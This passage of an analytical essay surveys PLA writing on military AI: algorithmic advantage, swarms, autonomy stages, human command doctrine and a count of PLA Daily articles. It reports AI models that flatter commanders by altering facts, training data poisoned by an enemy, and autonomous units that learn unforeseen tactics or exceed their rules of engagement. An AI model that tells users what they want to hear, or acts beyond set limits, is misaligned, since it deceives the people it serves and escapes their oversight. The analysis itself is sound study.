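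The strong keep getting stronger only if being ahead makes an army learn faster. It may, because the winner loses fewer sensors and holds more ground to collect data from. But the loser sees more of its own mistakes and has a more urgent reason to correct them. The winner's data also go out of date when the loser changes its methods.

A lead can also shrink because both sides' software has little left to learn. Suppose one army's software misidentifies 4 percent of targets and the other's 16 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. If both armies halve their error rates every month, after three months the rates are 0.5 and 2 percent, and the gap is 1.5 points. The leader's software still makes a quarter as many mistakes, but the difference on the battlefield is now small.

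The compounding argument is strongest when there is a lot left to learn about a task and the war is long enough to learn it. In a short war, what an army learned beforehand matters most. Sheng, Liang and Song account for this by calling for "offline evolution" in peacetime that continues smoothly into "online evolution" in war.

The PLA's peacetime learning still looks like ordinary engineering, in which someone has to bring lessons back from training and program them. In *"数智参谋"的算法升级了* ("The 'Digital Staff Officer' Gets an Algorithm Upgrade"), a PLA Daily reporter (2026) visited a unit's software workshop and found an engineer watching code scroll down a screen, beside a kit bag still muddy from the training ground.

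Constant revision also has a drawback, as Yang Lan (2026) recognises in *把握好智能化联合作战筹划中的辩证关系* ("Handling the Dialectical Relationships in Intelligentized Joint Operational Planning"). Yang wants planners to update their plans from live battlefield data but insists on a stable plan made beforehand, without which operations could fall into disorder. If every unit's software changes overnight, a commander may not know in the morning how the units will behave.

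### Zhu Xiaoqian's optimal plans

Zhu Xiaoqian, a serving major general, makes much of this case in a *China Military Science* article that calls for optimal plans and automated decisions. Zhu also wants the PLA to gather and analyse enormous amounts of combat data so that commanders can see the situation in real time. Bloomberg covered the article in August 2026, and Sizov's Ukrainian report relays that coverage.

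Zhu places cognitive warfare, rather than traditional physical warfare, at the core of advanced combat power, and argues that the PLA should use AI to outdo an opponent in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. But Zhu does not expect algorithms to win without new weapons. The article also calls for breakthroughs in hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems, and argues that China can gain relatively large strategic advantages from fairly small investments.

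A plan can be optimal only for a particular goal and model of the enemy. Software designed to save ammunition will produce a different plan from software designed to save soldiers, and somebody has to choose the goal. Zhang and Meng would accept a plan that is satisfactory rather than optimal.

An optimal plan may also be predictable. An enemy with similar software and data could calculate the same plan and prepare for it. Good poker players vary their play for this reason. A well-designed planning program would have to do the same, sometimes choosing a plan that looks slightly worse.

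### Poisoned data and deception

Data poisoning means slipping false examples into a system's training data. An enemy who knew that the PLA was recording radio signals to find stealth aircraft could create odd disturbances in those signals throughout peacetime, until the software treated them as normal. The software would then also treat signs of real aircraft as normal when war began.

The 2020 PLA Daily essay that described the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma also warned that algorithms built on big data are still fragile when the data are poisoned, and noted that breaking into an enemy's systems is normal in war. Sheng, Liang and Song also list data poisoning among their worries.

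Poisoning is a particular problem for the argument about learning. A system that learns from the battlefield learns partly from what the enemy chooses to show it, so the faster it updates, the sooner a trick can spread through the whole force. Careful checks would catch some tricks but slow the updates. Sheng, Liang and Song recommend testing throughout a system's life, stability tests before anyone uses it, and designs that let engineers trace how it reached a result. These precautions are sensible, but their rule of handing low-confidence cases to a person will not catch a well-poisoned system, because it will be wrong with high confidence.

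Deception can also work by fooling sensors in the field, without touching the training data. Chang Chih-wei, writing in a Taiwanese navy journal about PLA wargaming, describes two Chinese decision systems called "War Skull" (戰顱) and "Prophet" (先知). Chang believes they can fill in the missing parts of a picture and so expose forces Taiwan has hidden, and proposes polluting their data and luring them with decoys. A system that fills gaps by inference is vulnerable to this, since a few convincing decoys may lead it to infer a whole unit that isn't there.

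Commanders can be misled by their own AI models, even without enemy interference. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu (2026) reports that PLA Daily described AI models altering facts to suit a user's biases as a "severe threat". A general who is sure that the enemy will land in the north, for example, might receive a summary that makes a northern landing look likely, and the bias is harder to notice the better the model writes.

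*透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A Look at Uncertainty in Intelligentized Operational Command"), a PLA Daily essay (2026), argues that technology has made the battlefield more transparent, but uncertainty remains in every link of the command chain in a less visible form. Software that fills in the blank areas on a map removes the warning that information is missing there.

In *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How Command Competence Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms"), another PLA Daily essayist (2026) repeats the usual division of labour, in which people understand complicated situations, judge values and bear the final responsibility. If this is right, intelligence superiority depends on how well people and software perform together, and an army with inferior software could still have it.

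### Broken links and scarce data

A missile crew cannot use an algorithm in a computing centre without a connection to the centre. Sheng, Liang and Song warn that cyberattacks could paralyse command links, and that automated decisions could spread one node's failure until the whole system collapses. Zhang Xicheng called algorithms the "key to victory", but wrote in the same essay that even an advanced device is a "technological ornament" (科技摆件) if data do not flow and trained people are lacking.

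The usual Chinese reply is to spread the system out. Sheng, Liang and Song want a mesh instead of a chain, so that messages have other routes when one link fails. They would also turn sensing, deciding and striking into services that any platform can draw from a common "capability pool", and use AI to detect and isolate faults. Li Minghai's "cloud brain", which Iida describes, would link scattered units and quickly rebuild its network after a cyberattack.

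Spreading the system out would probably help it survive, but would also make it perform somewhat worse. Much of the advantage Li and Zhao describe comes from supercomputers, and a vehicle that has lost contact has only its own computer and the model and data it last received. Li and Zhao allow for loading strike plans into weapons beforehand, but those plans go out of date quickly once the targets move. An enemy could cut the links for this reason, so an army with the better central algorithm may have to fight much of a war with something cruder.

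Another problem is that the PLA has not fought a large war since the one against Vietnam in 1979. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) lists shortages of talent and trustworthy data sets, along with bias and unreliability, among the main obstacles to AI-enabled command. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to describe the difficulties that Chinese experts themselves see.

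Sheng, Liang and Song write that wars, training, exercises and tests have produced unprecedented amounts of data. Both assessments could be true, since the PLA may have a great deal of data on its own vehicles but very little on how an American carrier group behaves under fire.

Simulation is the main Chinese answer, and Nouwens expects it both to train troops who have never fought and to supply data for a future "command brain". It is only a partial answer, because a simulated war includes only the enemy behaviour its designers thought of, and a system trained in it may become very good at beating an enemy unlike any real one. Zhang Xicheng prefers exercises against live opponents, who can behave in ways the software doesn't predict, though they are still Chinese officers guessing how foreigners would fight.

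### Copying

A rival can also end an algorithmic lead by catching up. Stolen software runs as soon as the thief has suitable computers, whereas a country that steals an aircraft's blueprints still has to build the factory. Engineers can learn from published research or captured drones, and even knowing only that a method works helps them decide what to try.

Two PLA Daily essays from November 2026 give opposite impressions of how long a lead would last. Zhang Xicheng warned that a country that falls even slightly behind will hardly get another chance to overtake. Less than two weeks earlier, Sheng, Liang and Song had written that intelligent technology has a relatively low threshold and spreads through many channels. They were worried about misuse, but the technology would spread easily to competitors too.

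Zhang's essay offers a possible answer to the problem that software can be copied. It attributes lasting advantage to the connected system and the people who understand both algorithms and tactics, which are much harder to copy than a program. An army that had them could soon regain a lost lead in software, while a rival with a stolen program might not know how to adapt it when the enemy changed tactics.

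## War between machines: Chinese visions of unmanned combat

Li Fenglei, the missile-company engineer who wrote of winning through algorithms, also expected machines to do most of the fighting. Li called this "machine-led warfare". In Iida's summary, people withdraw to the rear, where they decide strategy and command the campaign, while unmanned systems handle the tactical side.

Chinese writers agree on much of this. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that all the writers in their survey expected AI to reduce the need for people on the battlefield. The US Air Force's Air University also describes a consensus about unmanned warfare among PLA scholars, who have seen how useful drones were in recent conflicts. Chinese writers differ more over how far the change will go and who will give the orders.

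### Pang Hongliang's war without soldiers

Pang Hongliang, a senior colonel who teaches at NDU, published *Intelligentized War* (智能化战争) in 2004, thirteen years before Xi's speech to the Party congress. He later wrote another book on the subject, which came out in Japan under a title that refers to a "people-friendly" kind of war. A Japanese reader, Nishio, posted detailed notes on the Japanese edition online.

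Pang argues that the fear of mass death, above all from nuclear retaliation, has until now held states back from war. But after the Americans lost nobody in combat in Kosovo in 1999, the idea of war without casualties spread. In Pang's view, a government that sends its own people to fight an enemy's robots suffers serious political damage, so it will send robots too, and war will become something "machines do to each other".

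People still command in this vision of war. Pang describes how radio moved decisions from the individual soldier to headquarters, and how better sensors then sent headquarters more data than its staff could process. Software takes over part of that processing, and as it improves, one person can control more drones at once.

Pang questions whether a state still needs to conquer and occupy territory, and lose lives doing so, when it could reach its political goals by breaking the enemy's will directly. Takagi relays Pang's most extreme scenario, in which a tiny machine, perhaps disguised as a small animal, slips into the room of a president or a military commander. At the right moment it threatens the target or the target's family and conveys the attacker's demands in text, speech or pictures. It could also kill the target. Pang admits that an assassination might enrage the target's country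 and make its policy more radical, and therefore wants propaganda to discredit the leaders first.

Others have shared Pang's idea of assassination by drone. Iida reports that Li Zhanghai and two co-authors proposed it in PLA Daily in February 2020, arguing that very small drones would be simpler, safer and cheaper to use for this than missiles or special forces.

Pang's example of a direct blow to the enemy's will is the killing of Osama bin Laden, an odd choice because American commandos killed him in person and al-Qaeda carried on without him. Takagi compares the idea to a prediction made in the 1920s by the air-war theorist Giulio Douhet that terrified citizens would force their governments to make peace once bombers could reach the capital. Takagi thinks that strategic bombing made no country surrender in the Second World War, and that AI may disappoint in the same way.

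Nishio objects to the word "people-friendly" because the people who survive such a war belong to the technologically advanced side, while drones assassinate people on the other side. Nishio also points out that nuclear retaliation is as dangerous as ever, so a great power that wanted to kill another's leaders would have to do it secretly.

Takagi describes Pang's methods as one strategist's ideas, not an official plan, but finds it remarkable that Xi later adopted the theory Pang had long worked on. Xi publicly adopted only the general goal of intelligentization, which does not commit the PLA to robot assassins or wars without casualties.

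### Wu Mingxi's "civilized warfare"

Wu Mingxi, who writes on military technology, has a similar hope. In the publisher's description of *Intelligent Warfare* (2022), the English edition of a Chinese book by Wu, the warring parties fight "through virtual and unmanned systems", which may spare them the brutality and high death toll of earlier wars. The description uses the phrase "future civilized warfare". People are still the parties to such a war, and they use machines to fight it. The concluding chapter is titled "Is There a Bright Future?", which suggests that Wu is not certain it will turn out well.

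The Chinese military-technical establishment took the book seriously. In the summer of 2020 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control and a defence publisher organised an online forum about it, where Wu gave eight lectures. The institute's chairman, Fei Aiguo, wrote in an endorsement that the book's chapters on AI and command had been especially useful.

Wu's examples are less civilized than the forecast, because machines killed people in all of them. They include the American strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, the remote assassination of Iranian nuclear scientists and the drone war over Nagorno-Karabakh. There has not yet been a war in which machines mainly destroyed other machines.

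Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that governments will start more wars if robots make war less deadly and less expensive. They also thought cheap robots would help weak states resist strong ones, and help terrorists. Others in the survey disagreed, partly because they expected AI weapons to be about as destructive as nuclear ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robot warfare would spare people. Pang's argument about the political consequences of casualties supports the first group. A government that expects none of its soldiers to die has one less reason to avoid war, so total deaths might rise even if each war killed fewer people.

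### Why send machines

The most obvious reason for unmanned combat is cost. Jia and Wang, who otherwise play down the effect of AI on war, agree that AI makes unmanned units cheaper. Lan Shunzheng of the Yuanwang think tank, one of the writers in Iida's study, expects 3D printing to help mass-produce them.

Commanders can also risk a machine where they would hesitate to risk a crew. An article in *China National Defense Daily* gave the example of the early-warning aircraft a fleet relies on to see its surroundings. If the enemy shoots one down, its crew is lost and the fleet loses much of its view of the battle. Drones could fly ahead of the aircraft and do the dangerous part of the search, while others jammed the enemy's radar or acted as decoys to draw fire.

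Machines do not tire, and they can work in extreme heat or cold, without oxygen, or in radioactive areas. Some Chinese writers therefore imagine using them for ambushes. One essay in the CNA survey describes "Trojan horse operations" (木马式作战), in which unmanned systems move secretly to a position chosen in advance and launch a surprise attack from there. Another essay suggests positioning them in the deep sea near an important strait.

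The unmanned tactic that Chinese writers discuss most is the swarm, a large number of cheap drones that coordinate among themselves. Chai Shan, a regular contributor to PLA Daily, wrote in July 2019 that a swarm costs less than the air-to-ground missiles that would otherwise be used, can complete its mission after losing some of its drones, and is hard to stop because it is so spread out.

Tao Liang, writing in the Party newspaper *Study Times* in 2018, expected drone swarms to exhaust expensive defences. As a hypothetical example, if 100 drones costing $50,000 each attacked a warship carrying 60 interceptor missiles costing $1 million each, 40 drones would get through even if every interceptor hit, and the ship would have spent $60 million to destroy $3 million worth of drones. Tao also foresaw "wars of attrition" between swarms. Li Minghai of NDU instead expected AI to make forces so efficient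 that smaller units could do what large ones had done before.

The cost comparison changes if the ship has cheaper ways to stop a drone. A 2021 PLA Daily essay on drones and counter-drone warfare describes the defender's "toolset" as fairly rich, with cheap and expensive weapons, traditional air defences and new devices. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Armenia used its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles against Azerbaijan's drones, but still lost. Electronic attack can be more effective. When 13 drones attacked a Russian air base in Syria, Russian troops took control of six of them electronically, according to Dong Jianmin's 2019 essay in the CNA survey.

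Jamming gives an army a reason besides speed to make its drones autonomous. A drone that needs an operator's approval becomes useless when it loses its radio link, but one that can choose its own targets can keep fighting. An army that expects heavy jamming may therefore give its drones more freedom than it would like, even for tasks slow enough for a person to make the decisions.

### Intelligence against intelligence

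Sheng, Liang and Song use the example of swarms to argue that every army will have to adopt AI. In their essay of 12 November 2026, they write that swarms are too unpredictable for traditional forces, which work from plans made in advance. They argue that only more advanced AI can cope with the changes AI has brought to the battlefield, an idea they express as 以优胜优、以智克智, roughly "beat the superior with the superior, and overcome intelligence with intelligence".

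This is plausible for a swarm that keeps changing its tactics, because a human staff could hardly replan fast enough. It is less plausible as a general rule. Electronic warfare defeated the drones in Syria, and autonomous systems depend on electricity, networks and command centres, which an enemy can attack with ordinary weapons. One essayist in the CNA survey wrote that every weapon has its Achilles heel and that human ingenuity is the "magic weapon" for finding it.

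### The three stages

Sheng, Liang and Song expect the change to come in three stages, to which they attach no dates.

1. In the enabling stage (赋能增效阶段), an army adds AI to the forces it already has and leaves their structure alone. The AI makes individual parts work better. Meanwhile the army collects data, tests the technology and builds trust between people and machines. An air-defence unit at this stage might have software that sorts its radar contacts, with the same officers reporting to the same headquarters.
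2. In the reconstruction stage (体系重构阶段), AI has spread so far that it turns from an optional extra into a necessity, and the army rebuilds itself around it. There are fewer levels of command, some systems act by themselves, and units from different services form mixed groups. The air-defence unit might now take data from a ship and pass a target to an aircraft, without going through three headquarters.
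3. In the stage of autonomous evolution (自主演进阶段), the combat system senses, decides and coordinates by itself, and also learns and adapts by itself. The unit's software might notice that the enemy's decoys have changed and alter its own methods in response.

Each stage responds to a problem in the one before. AI that works well inside an old structure is soon limited by that structure, which gives the army a reason to rebuild it. The rebuilt force still cannot do everything commanders want, which pushes the army towards autonomy.

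The authors concede that people may end up "out of the loop", but insist that the third stage is "by no means 'unmanned' in the simple sense" (绝非简单意义上的“无人化”). Machines would do the heavy and dangerous work, such as processing data and breaking through defences, while people would concentrate on strategy, risk and ethical choices. The authors argue that the more the algorithms dominate, the more people need to bind them with rules and supervise them.

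People write the rules in advance, but the system is supposed to keep changing. A rule against firing on airliners, for example, would not stop a system from learning to hide its own drones behind them. Somebody would have to notice the new behaviour and write a new rule, but in the third stage the system may change faster than its supervisors can review it.

### Black boxes, cascades and loss of control

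The same essay ends with a list of risks, beginning with the "black box". An AI system can offer a commander several plans without showing how it arrived at them, and even its developers do not fully understand how it works internally. The essay warns that an army might not discover a misjudgement in time or find the cause of a failure quickly, and that nobody could say who was responsible when a system behaved abnormally. This is a problem for the essay's own proposal, because a "final arbiter" who cannot see the reasons for a plan has little basis for overruling it.

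They also worry that closely connected forces, though they fight better, are fragile. One failed node can spread its failure to the others through automated decisions until the whole system collapses, and an enemy could start such a cascade by misleading the sensors. Their main remedy is a mesh of many links, which works well when the enemy destroys a node because messages can go around it. The mesh works less well when a faulty node keeps running, because the extra links would give its mistakes more ways to spread. It therefore also needs the monitoring they recommend, in which AI detects and isolates faulty parts.

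Their last worry is an arms race that ends in loss of control. Highly autonomous offensive weapons might make conflicts easier to start, cause more misjudgements and upset the strategic balance. International rules are missing or out of date. They call for a governance framework with wide participation and "red lines" for military AI, but do not say where the lines should be.

This caution predates recent AI, since PLA Daily printed similar warnings in 2020. But the warnings now appear in an essay that urges the PLA to move towards autonomy.

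### Chai Shan on the future of air war

Chai Shan returned to the subject in PLA Daily in September 2025 with an article titled "How Will the Form of Air Warfare Change in the Future?" The Washington Times (2026) reported on it the following February, using a translation by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank. The Washington Times called it an "internal Chinese military report", which is misleading because the article was published in a daily newspaper.

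Chai writes that air warfare will "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized. Unmanned aircraft would lead the fighting in self-coordinating, adaptive clusters, under AI systems for decision-making and management. Crewed aircraft would still fly, accompanied by formations of drones that extend their sensors and add to their weapons. Stealth aircraft with long-range and hypersonic missiles would spread out over a wide area and strike from beyond visual range.

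Chai wants to combine "hard kills", which destroy the enemy's smart weapons, with "soft kills", which attack its software. The soft kills would use deepfakes, viruses and "algorithmic fog" until the enemy's air force as a whole could no longer make sense of the battle. This resembles Pang's attack on the will, but Chai's target is a military system instead of a president.

Chai expects some of these methods "in the not-too-distant future" and calls them "mosaic warfare" and "decision-centric warfare", among other names. Both terms come from American military writing, so Chai may be describing where advanced air forces in general are heading, not only what the PLA is building.

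The translators judged that the article had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA Reconceptualizes Control of the Air* had reached a similar conclusion about an article by Chai from May 2022. That article appeared in a special PLA Daily column for research on war, which the foundation took as a sign that the CMC wanted officers to study it. The foundation also noted that Chai's affiliation is unclear. These judgements are good evidence that Chai's ideas are acceptable to the PLA's leaders, but much weaker evidence that anyone has approved a plan based on them.

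### Forecasts and proposals

Predicting that machines will do the fighting is different from proposing that they should command. He Lei, for example, wrote in PLA Daily in 2019 that autonomous systems would replace people wherever they could, but that people would remain behind the scenes, mainly as commanders and staff officers. Chai's essay of June 2019 is harder to classify because Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite it both for the prediction that AI will run the OODA loop so well that it replaces people and for the doctrine that people remain decisive.

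Other writers divide the work between people and machines more exactly. Wei Dong and Kai Gao would have people deploy forces, choose targets and define success, after which AI-enabled weapons would do reconnaissance, carry out strikes and assess damage by themselves. Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen expect a smaller human role, with "higher-level AI" weapons coordinating operations, setting the pace of battle and making decisions alone. They are making a prediction about weapons that do not exist yet, which does not necessarily mean they favour it.

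Proposals to transfer command to AI, such as the preset rules of Sheng, Liang and Song, are narrower than the forecasts. Yuan Yun and colleagues at AMS would let AI command air and missile defence, but even they want people to keep making the final strategic decisions, however rapidly AI improves.

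## People as the decisive factor: Mao's doctrine and the official line on commanders

The rule that people must make the final decisions goes back to lectures that Mao Zedong gave in May and June 1938 at Yan'an, the Communists' wartime base in north-western China. In *On Protracted War*, Mao (1938) argued that weapons matter in war but do not decide it: "it is people, not things, that are decisive". PLA writers still repeat the sentence, and the official position on AI builds on it.

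### The war Mao was describing

When Mao spoke, China had been fighting a full-scale Japanese invasion for ten months and was losing. Xuzhou had just fallen and Wuhan was in danger. Many Chinese had concluded that a country with inferior arms was bound to lose. Mao called this the theory that "weapons decide everything". He also criticized optimists who expected a quick victory, because he thought Japan was clearly stronger for the time being.

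Mao answered the pessimists by arguing that armies and factories need people to run them. In Japan, a small minority ran them by coercion, in a war that he thought most people, including most Japanese, would oppose. Japan was also short of soldiers, money and raw materials, while China was so large that it could lose its main cities and keep fighting. He therefore expected a Chinese retreat, then a long stalemate in which guerrillas wore the occupiers down, and finally a counter-offensive.

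Mao accepted that determination does not always beat weapons. Big countries often annex small ones, he said, and a strong reactionary country can destroy a weak progressive one. He also expected China to capture arms, build war industries and get help from abroad until it could attack fortified positions that were too strong for it in 1938. The people would win the war largely by changing the balance of weapons, which would take years. Japan eventually lost, but the American war in the Pacific contributed greatly to its defeat.

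Few of these conditions would hold in a war over Taiwan. It might be short, and much of the fighting would be at sea and in the air. The PLA would also be the attacker, so Mao's reasoning about an invaded population would, if anything, favour the defenders.

### From the population to the commander

In March 2023, a PLA Daily essay on "people's war" repeated Mao's sentence almost word for word and warned the PLA against the trap of fighting the same way as its enemy.

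The sentence is easy to extend to AI. People build the algorithms, choose the data, set the goals and decide when to switch a system on, so if machines win a battle, the people behind them have won it. This is true, but it would be equally true of an army whose machines made every decision in combat, so it is no guide to how much the machines should decide.

The word "people" has also changed its meaning. Mao meant the population, with its numbers and its willingness to endure, while writers on AI mostly mean the officer in command. A population's endurance doesn't justify giving one commander the final decision, so the official line needs other reasons.

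The usual reason given for keeping human commanders is responsibility. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, relays a 2025 PLA Daily article which argued that AI cannot settle who holds authority in war, because only a human commander can bear the risk and the responsibility. This argument is serious because an officer who will have to answer for a mistake has a reason to check before acting. Soldiers who risk their lives on an order may also want it to come from somebody who shares the risk or who, unlike a program, can be punished for wasting their lives.

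A small experiment in the 77th Group Army illustrated the point in everyday terms. In PLA Daily's *AI能当好连长吗* ("Can AI Be a Good Company Commander?"), Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun (2026) describe soldiers joking that if AI could command, nobody would need a company commander. Lin, the company's political instructor and the officer responsible for morale and Party work, overheard them. The Party branch then organised a role-play in which an AI system and Lin each played the commander.

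In the scenario, some of the company's soldiers ask for ten minutes' rest during an exhausting march through mountains. The AI system checks their physiological readings, finds that they have not reached their limits and orders them on. A corporal calls this heartless, and a private points out that pressing on could damage morale and cause injuries. Lin stops for a few minutes and tells the soldiers about a famous Chinese march behind enemy lines in the Korean War. They conclude that AI is useful for calculating firepower and planning routes, but would never tuck in a sleeping soldier's blanket or take responsibility in a crisis.

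The contest was rather unfair because the rules made the AI follow a preset algorithm while Lin could think freely. A current language model would probably also have suggested a rest, and perhaps the story. The point about responsibility still holds, because even a model that gave the right answer could not be held responsible for a soldier who collapsed.

But an officer can be responsible for a decision without making it. A ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep, and the commander of an air-defence unit could likewise answer for every missile an automated system fires. Responsibility is a reason to put a named person in charge of each system, and for that person to be careful about switching it on. It does not require that person to approve each shot, so writers who want machines to run air defence can accept the whole argument.

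### Hybrid intelligence

Another argument for keeping people is that they make the machines better. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi made this argument while directing the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which guides the PLA's research. Kania quotes him in *Minds at War* as saying that combining human and artificial intelligence can achieve the best result, and that "human-machine hybrid intelligence will be the highest form of future intelligence".

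Kania takes Liu's "hybrid" to mean a closer blend of human and machine than an officer reading a screen, one that draws on brain science and on brain-computer interfaces, which turn electrical signals from the brain into commands for a machine. A team at NUDT had worked on these interfaces for more than 20 years, and its equipment let people operate a robot or drive a vehicle this way. Some PLA researchers imagine linking the brains of commanders and their units in a network, though one of them, Wu Haitao, admits that the technology is far from mature.

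A person and a machine together can do better or worse than the machine alone, depending on how good each is and whether the person knows when to defer. Suppose software labels aircraft as hostile or harmless and gets 10 in every 100 wrong. An officer reviews the labels and catches six of the ten mistakes, but also overrules one correct label in 20. Four of the software's mistakes remain and the officer adds four or five new ones, so together they get about 8.5 wrong, slightly fewer than the software alone.

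Now suppose engineers improve the software until it gets only two in 100 wrong. With the same officer, the pair gets about 5.7 wrong, nearly three times as many as the software alone. On these hypothetical figures, the officer helps only if the software is wrong more than about 8 percent of the time. Something similar happened in chess, where for some years after Deep Blue a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Programs are now so good that a human partner adds little.

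War is less orderly than chess, and people may keep an advantage for a long time in judging an enemy's intentions or noticing that a situation is new. But Liu's claim that the hybrid will be the highest form of intelligence is a forecast about how far machines will improve, and not all Chinese researchers share it. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review from 2025 that covers military, medical and driving applications, describes the hybrid as an intermediate form on the way from weak to strong AI. If that is right, the argument for keeping a person in it may eventually no longer hold. The review also distinguishes between decisions led by people, led by machines and made jointly, depending on the task.

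### The Party and the gun

The Party has a political reason for wanting people in command, which also dates from 1938. Mao's closing speech to a Central Committee meeting that November, *Problems of War and Strategy* (Mao, 1938), is the usual source for the principle that the Party commands the gun and "the gun must never be allowed to command ...". *Cheka with Chinese Characteristics*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats this principle as the background to Xi's purge of the generals.

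The Party controls the army through people. It appoints the officers, organises them in Party committees and can dismiss or imprison them. It also puts a political commissar beside the commander of each service. None of these methods works on software, which cannot be deterred by dismissal or prison. If machines made the important decisions, power would move towards the people who wrote and updated the programs and supplied the data. The Party would then have to watch those people as closely as it now watches generals.

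A suspicious ruler could also trust software more than officers, because programs do not take bribes or form factions. Software that let Xi's own staff see and direct every unit might strengthen the Party's control of the military. Mao's principle that the Party commands the gun therefore rules out a machine the Party cannot control, but it leaves open whether an officer or a machine should make a given decision in combat.

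Xi's best-known recent statement on control is also too general to settle this. At the World AI Conference in 2026, he said that China would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and compared it to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua (2026) discussed the speech in PLA Daily in July, but they covered laws, technical safeguards and international cooperation and did not address who should command in battle.

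### Counting the official line

Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, has measured how often writers in the PLA's newspaper insist on human command. Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim then identified themes by searching for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, and counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander and not a machine.

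| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| The second count as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The shares in the last row are not in Lim's essay and are only approximate, because the keyword searches may have put some articles in the second group but not the first. They suggest that the official line has at least kept up with the enthusiasm for AI. The line appeared in PLA Daily a little less than once a week in 2018 and about three times a week in 2025.

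However, PLA Daily repeats the official line on commanders more often mostly because it writes about AI and command more often. The number of articles linking the two, where the question of authority naturally comes up, roughly tripled over the same period. Relative to that number, affirmations of the line grew only slightly.

Lim cautions that the counts measure how often the newspaper frames the matter in a certain way and do not involve a close reading of each article. Nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorization, so the articles cannot show what officers privately believe. Lim takes them as evidence of "institutional commitment", a position the PLA has kept authorizing and has declined to revise.

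Another weakness of the method is that an article can qualify by using a phrase such as "human-in-the-loop" and still allow machines a great deal of freedom. The November 2026 essay by Sheng, Liang and Song appeared too late for the study, but it would probably have qualified because they insist on final human control, even though they also expect that people may eventually be out of the loop.

Lim also found that arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumbered arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim advises against concluding from this that Party control has little to do with the official line, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA, and an argument in military language can serve a political purpose. Officers who defend the commander's authority may also be defending their own profession against algorithms or politicians.

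### Authority on paper

A commander can hold final authority and rarely use it. If a system fires within milliseconds, the commander has no time to intervene and can only have decided beforehand. The same lack of time makes the battlefield singularity plausible in missile defence. Even with plenty of time, a commander may approve whatever the software recommends.

In a December 2026 PLA Daily article, *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* ("Mastering Intelligence While Embracing It"), Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan (2026) warn that some commanders easily slide into dependence on algorithms and may even give up the final decision on matters of life and death. They want the human to be the last and most important "gate" (闸门). They argue that a machine can do things correctly, but choosing the right thing to do still depends on a person's experience, intuition and sense of responsibility.

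Sun and Li advise the commander to step in at once and take back the authority to decide if the system issues an order that conflicts with the plan of operations. They also call for firm limits on units that act by themselves, which might otherwise break the rules of engagement, or even cross political red lines, in pursuit of more destruction. They want the commander to keep some control over the main actions and key thresholds, but they also oppose the other extreme, in which a general with good data links is tempted to direct every small unit in person.

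These rules work when the mistake is visible and there is time to act on it. An order to attack the wrong town obviously conflicts with the plan, but a slightly worse choice of targets in the right town is harder to notice, and a commander who trusts the system will approve it.

A commander who approves 998 of 1,000 recommendations may be careless or may have very good software, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether the commander's review works. The PLA could test the review in exercises by planting bad recommendations among the good ones and counting how many the commander stops. If the commander stops almost none of them, the commander's final authority is a formality.

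A commander's judgement can also fail because an AI system agrees with it. The PLA Daily article on AI sycophancy that Liu Zhen reported in June 2026 traced this problem to how developers train models and to feedback from users. People tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so a model trained on those ratings learns to agree. According to the article, models may then endorse blatant errors and leave out alternatives, enclosing the user in an "information cocoon".

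The article described this as far more dangerous in the military than in daily life, and said it could cause miscalculation and needless losses in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming. Suppose a general prefers to cross a river at night and asks the software to assess the idea. A sycophantic system finds that night is best. The staff then test the plan in a wargame that runs on the same kind of model, and it confirms the result. The general still makes the final decision, as the doctrine requires, but without having heard any opinion independent of the general's own.

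Sun and Li fear the reverse, that the officer will defer to the machine. In either case the officer and the machine stop disagreeing, and a hybrid of the two catches mistakes mainly when they disagree. An army could reduce the risk by having staff officers question the system without telling it what the general prefers.

### Dissent among PLA scholars

Some Chinese military academics contradict Mao fairly directly. Kania quotes a forecast that AI will surpass firepower, machine power and information power to become "the most critical factor in determining the outcome of warfare". PLA writers can also cite a Marxist authority for the importance of technology. Engels held that technology changes ways of fighting, often against the commander's will, and PLA Daily opened an essay with this remark in October 2026.

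Some writers depart from the official line on whether people or machines should decide. Zhu Xiaoqian called for AI to automate decisions in real time in *China Military Science*, only months after the defence ministry had criticised the Americans for giving algorithms power over life and death. Kania also mentions scholars who have warned against autonomous decision-making. Wang Ronghui, formerly associated with an academy for the PLA's armoured forces, is closer to the official line. According to *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, Wang accepts that working with machines makes an army more efficient but argues that winning takes human initiative, thought and creativity.

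A serving major general was able to publish Zhu's proposal in a leading PLA journal, which suggests that the official line is quite flexible. It seems to require people to keep authority over the war as a whole, but leaves open how many of the smaller decisions they may delegate.

### The purges

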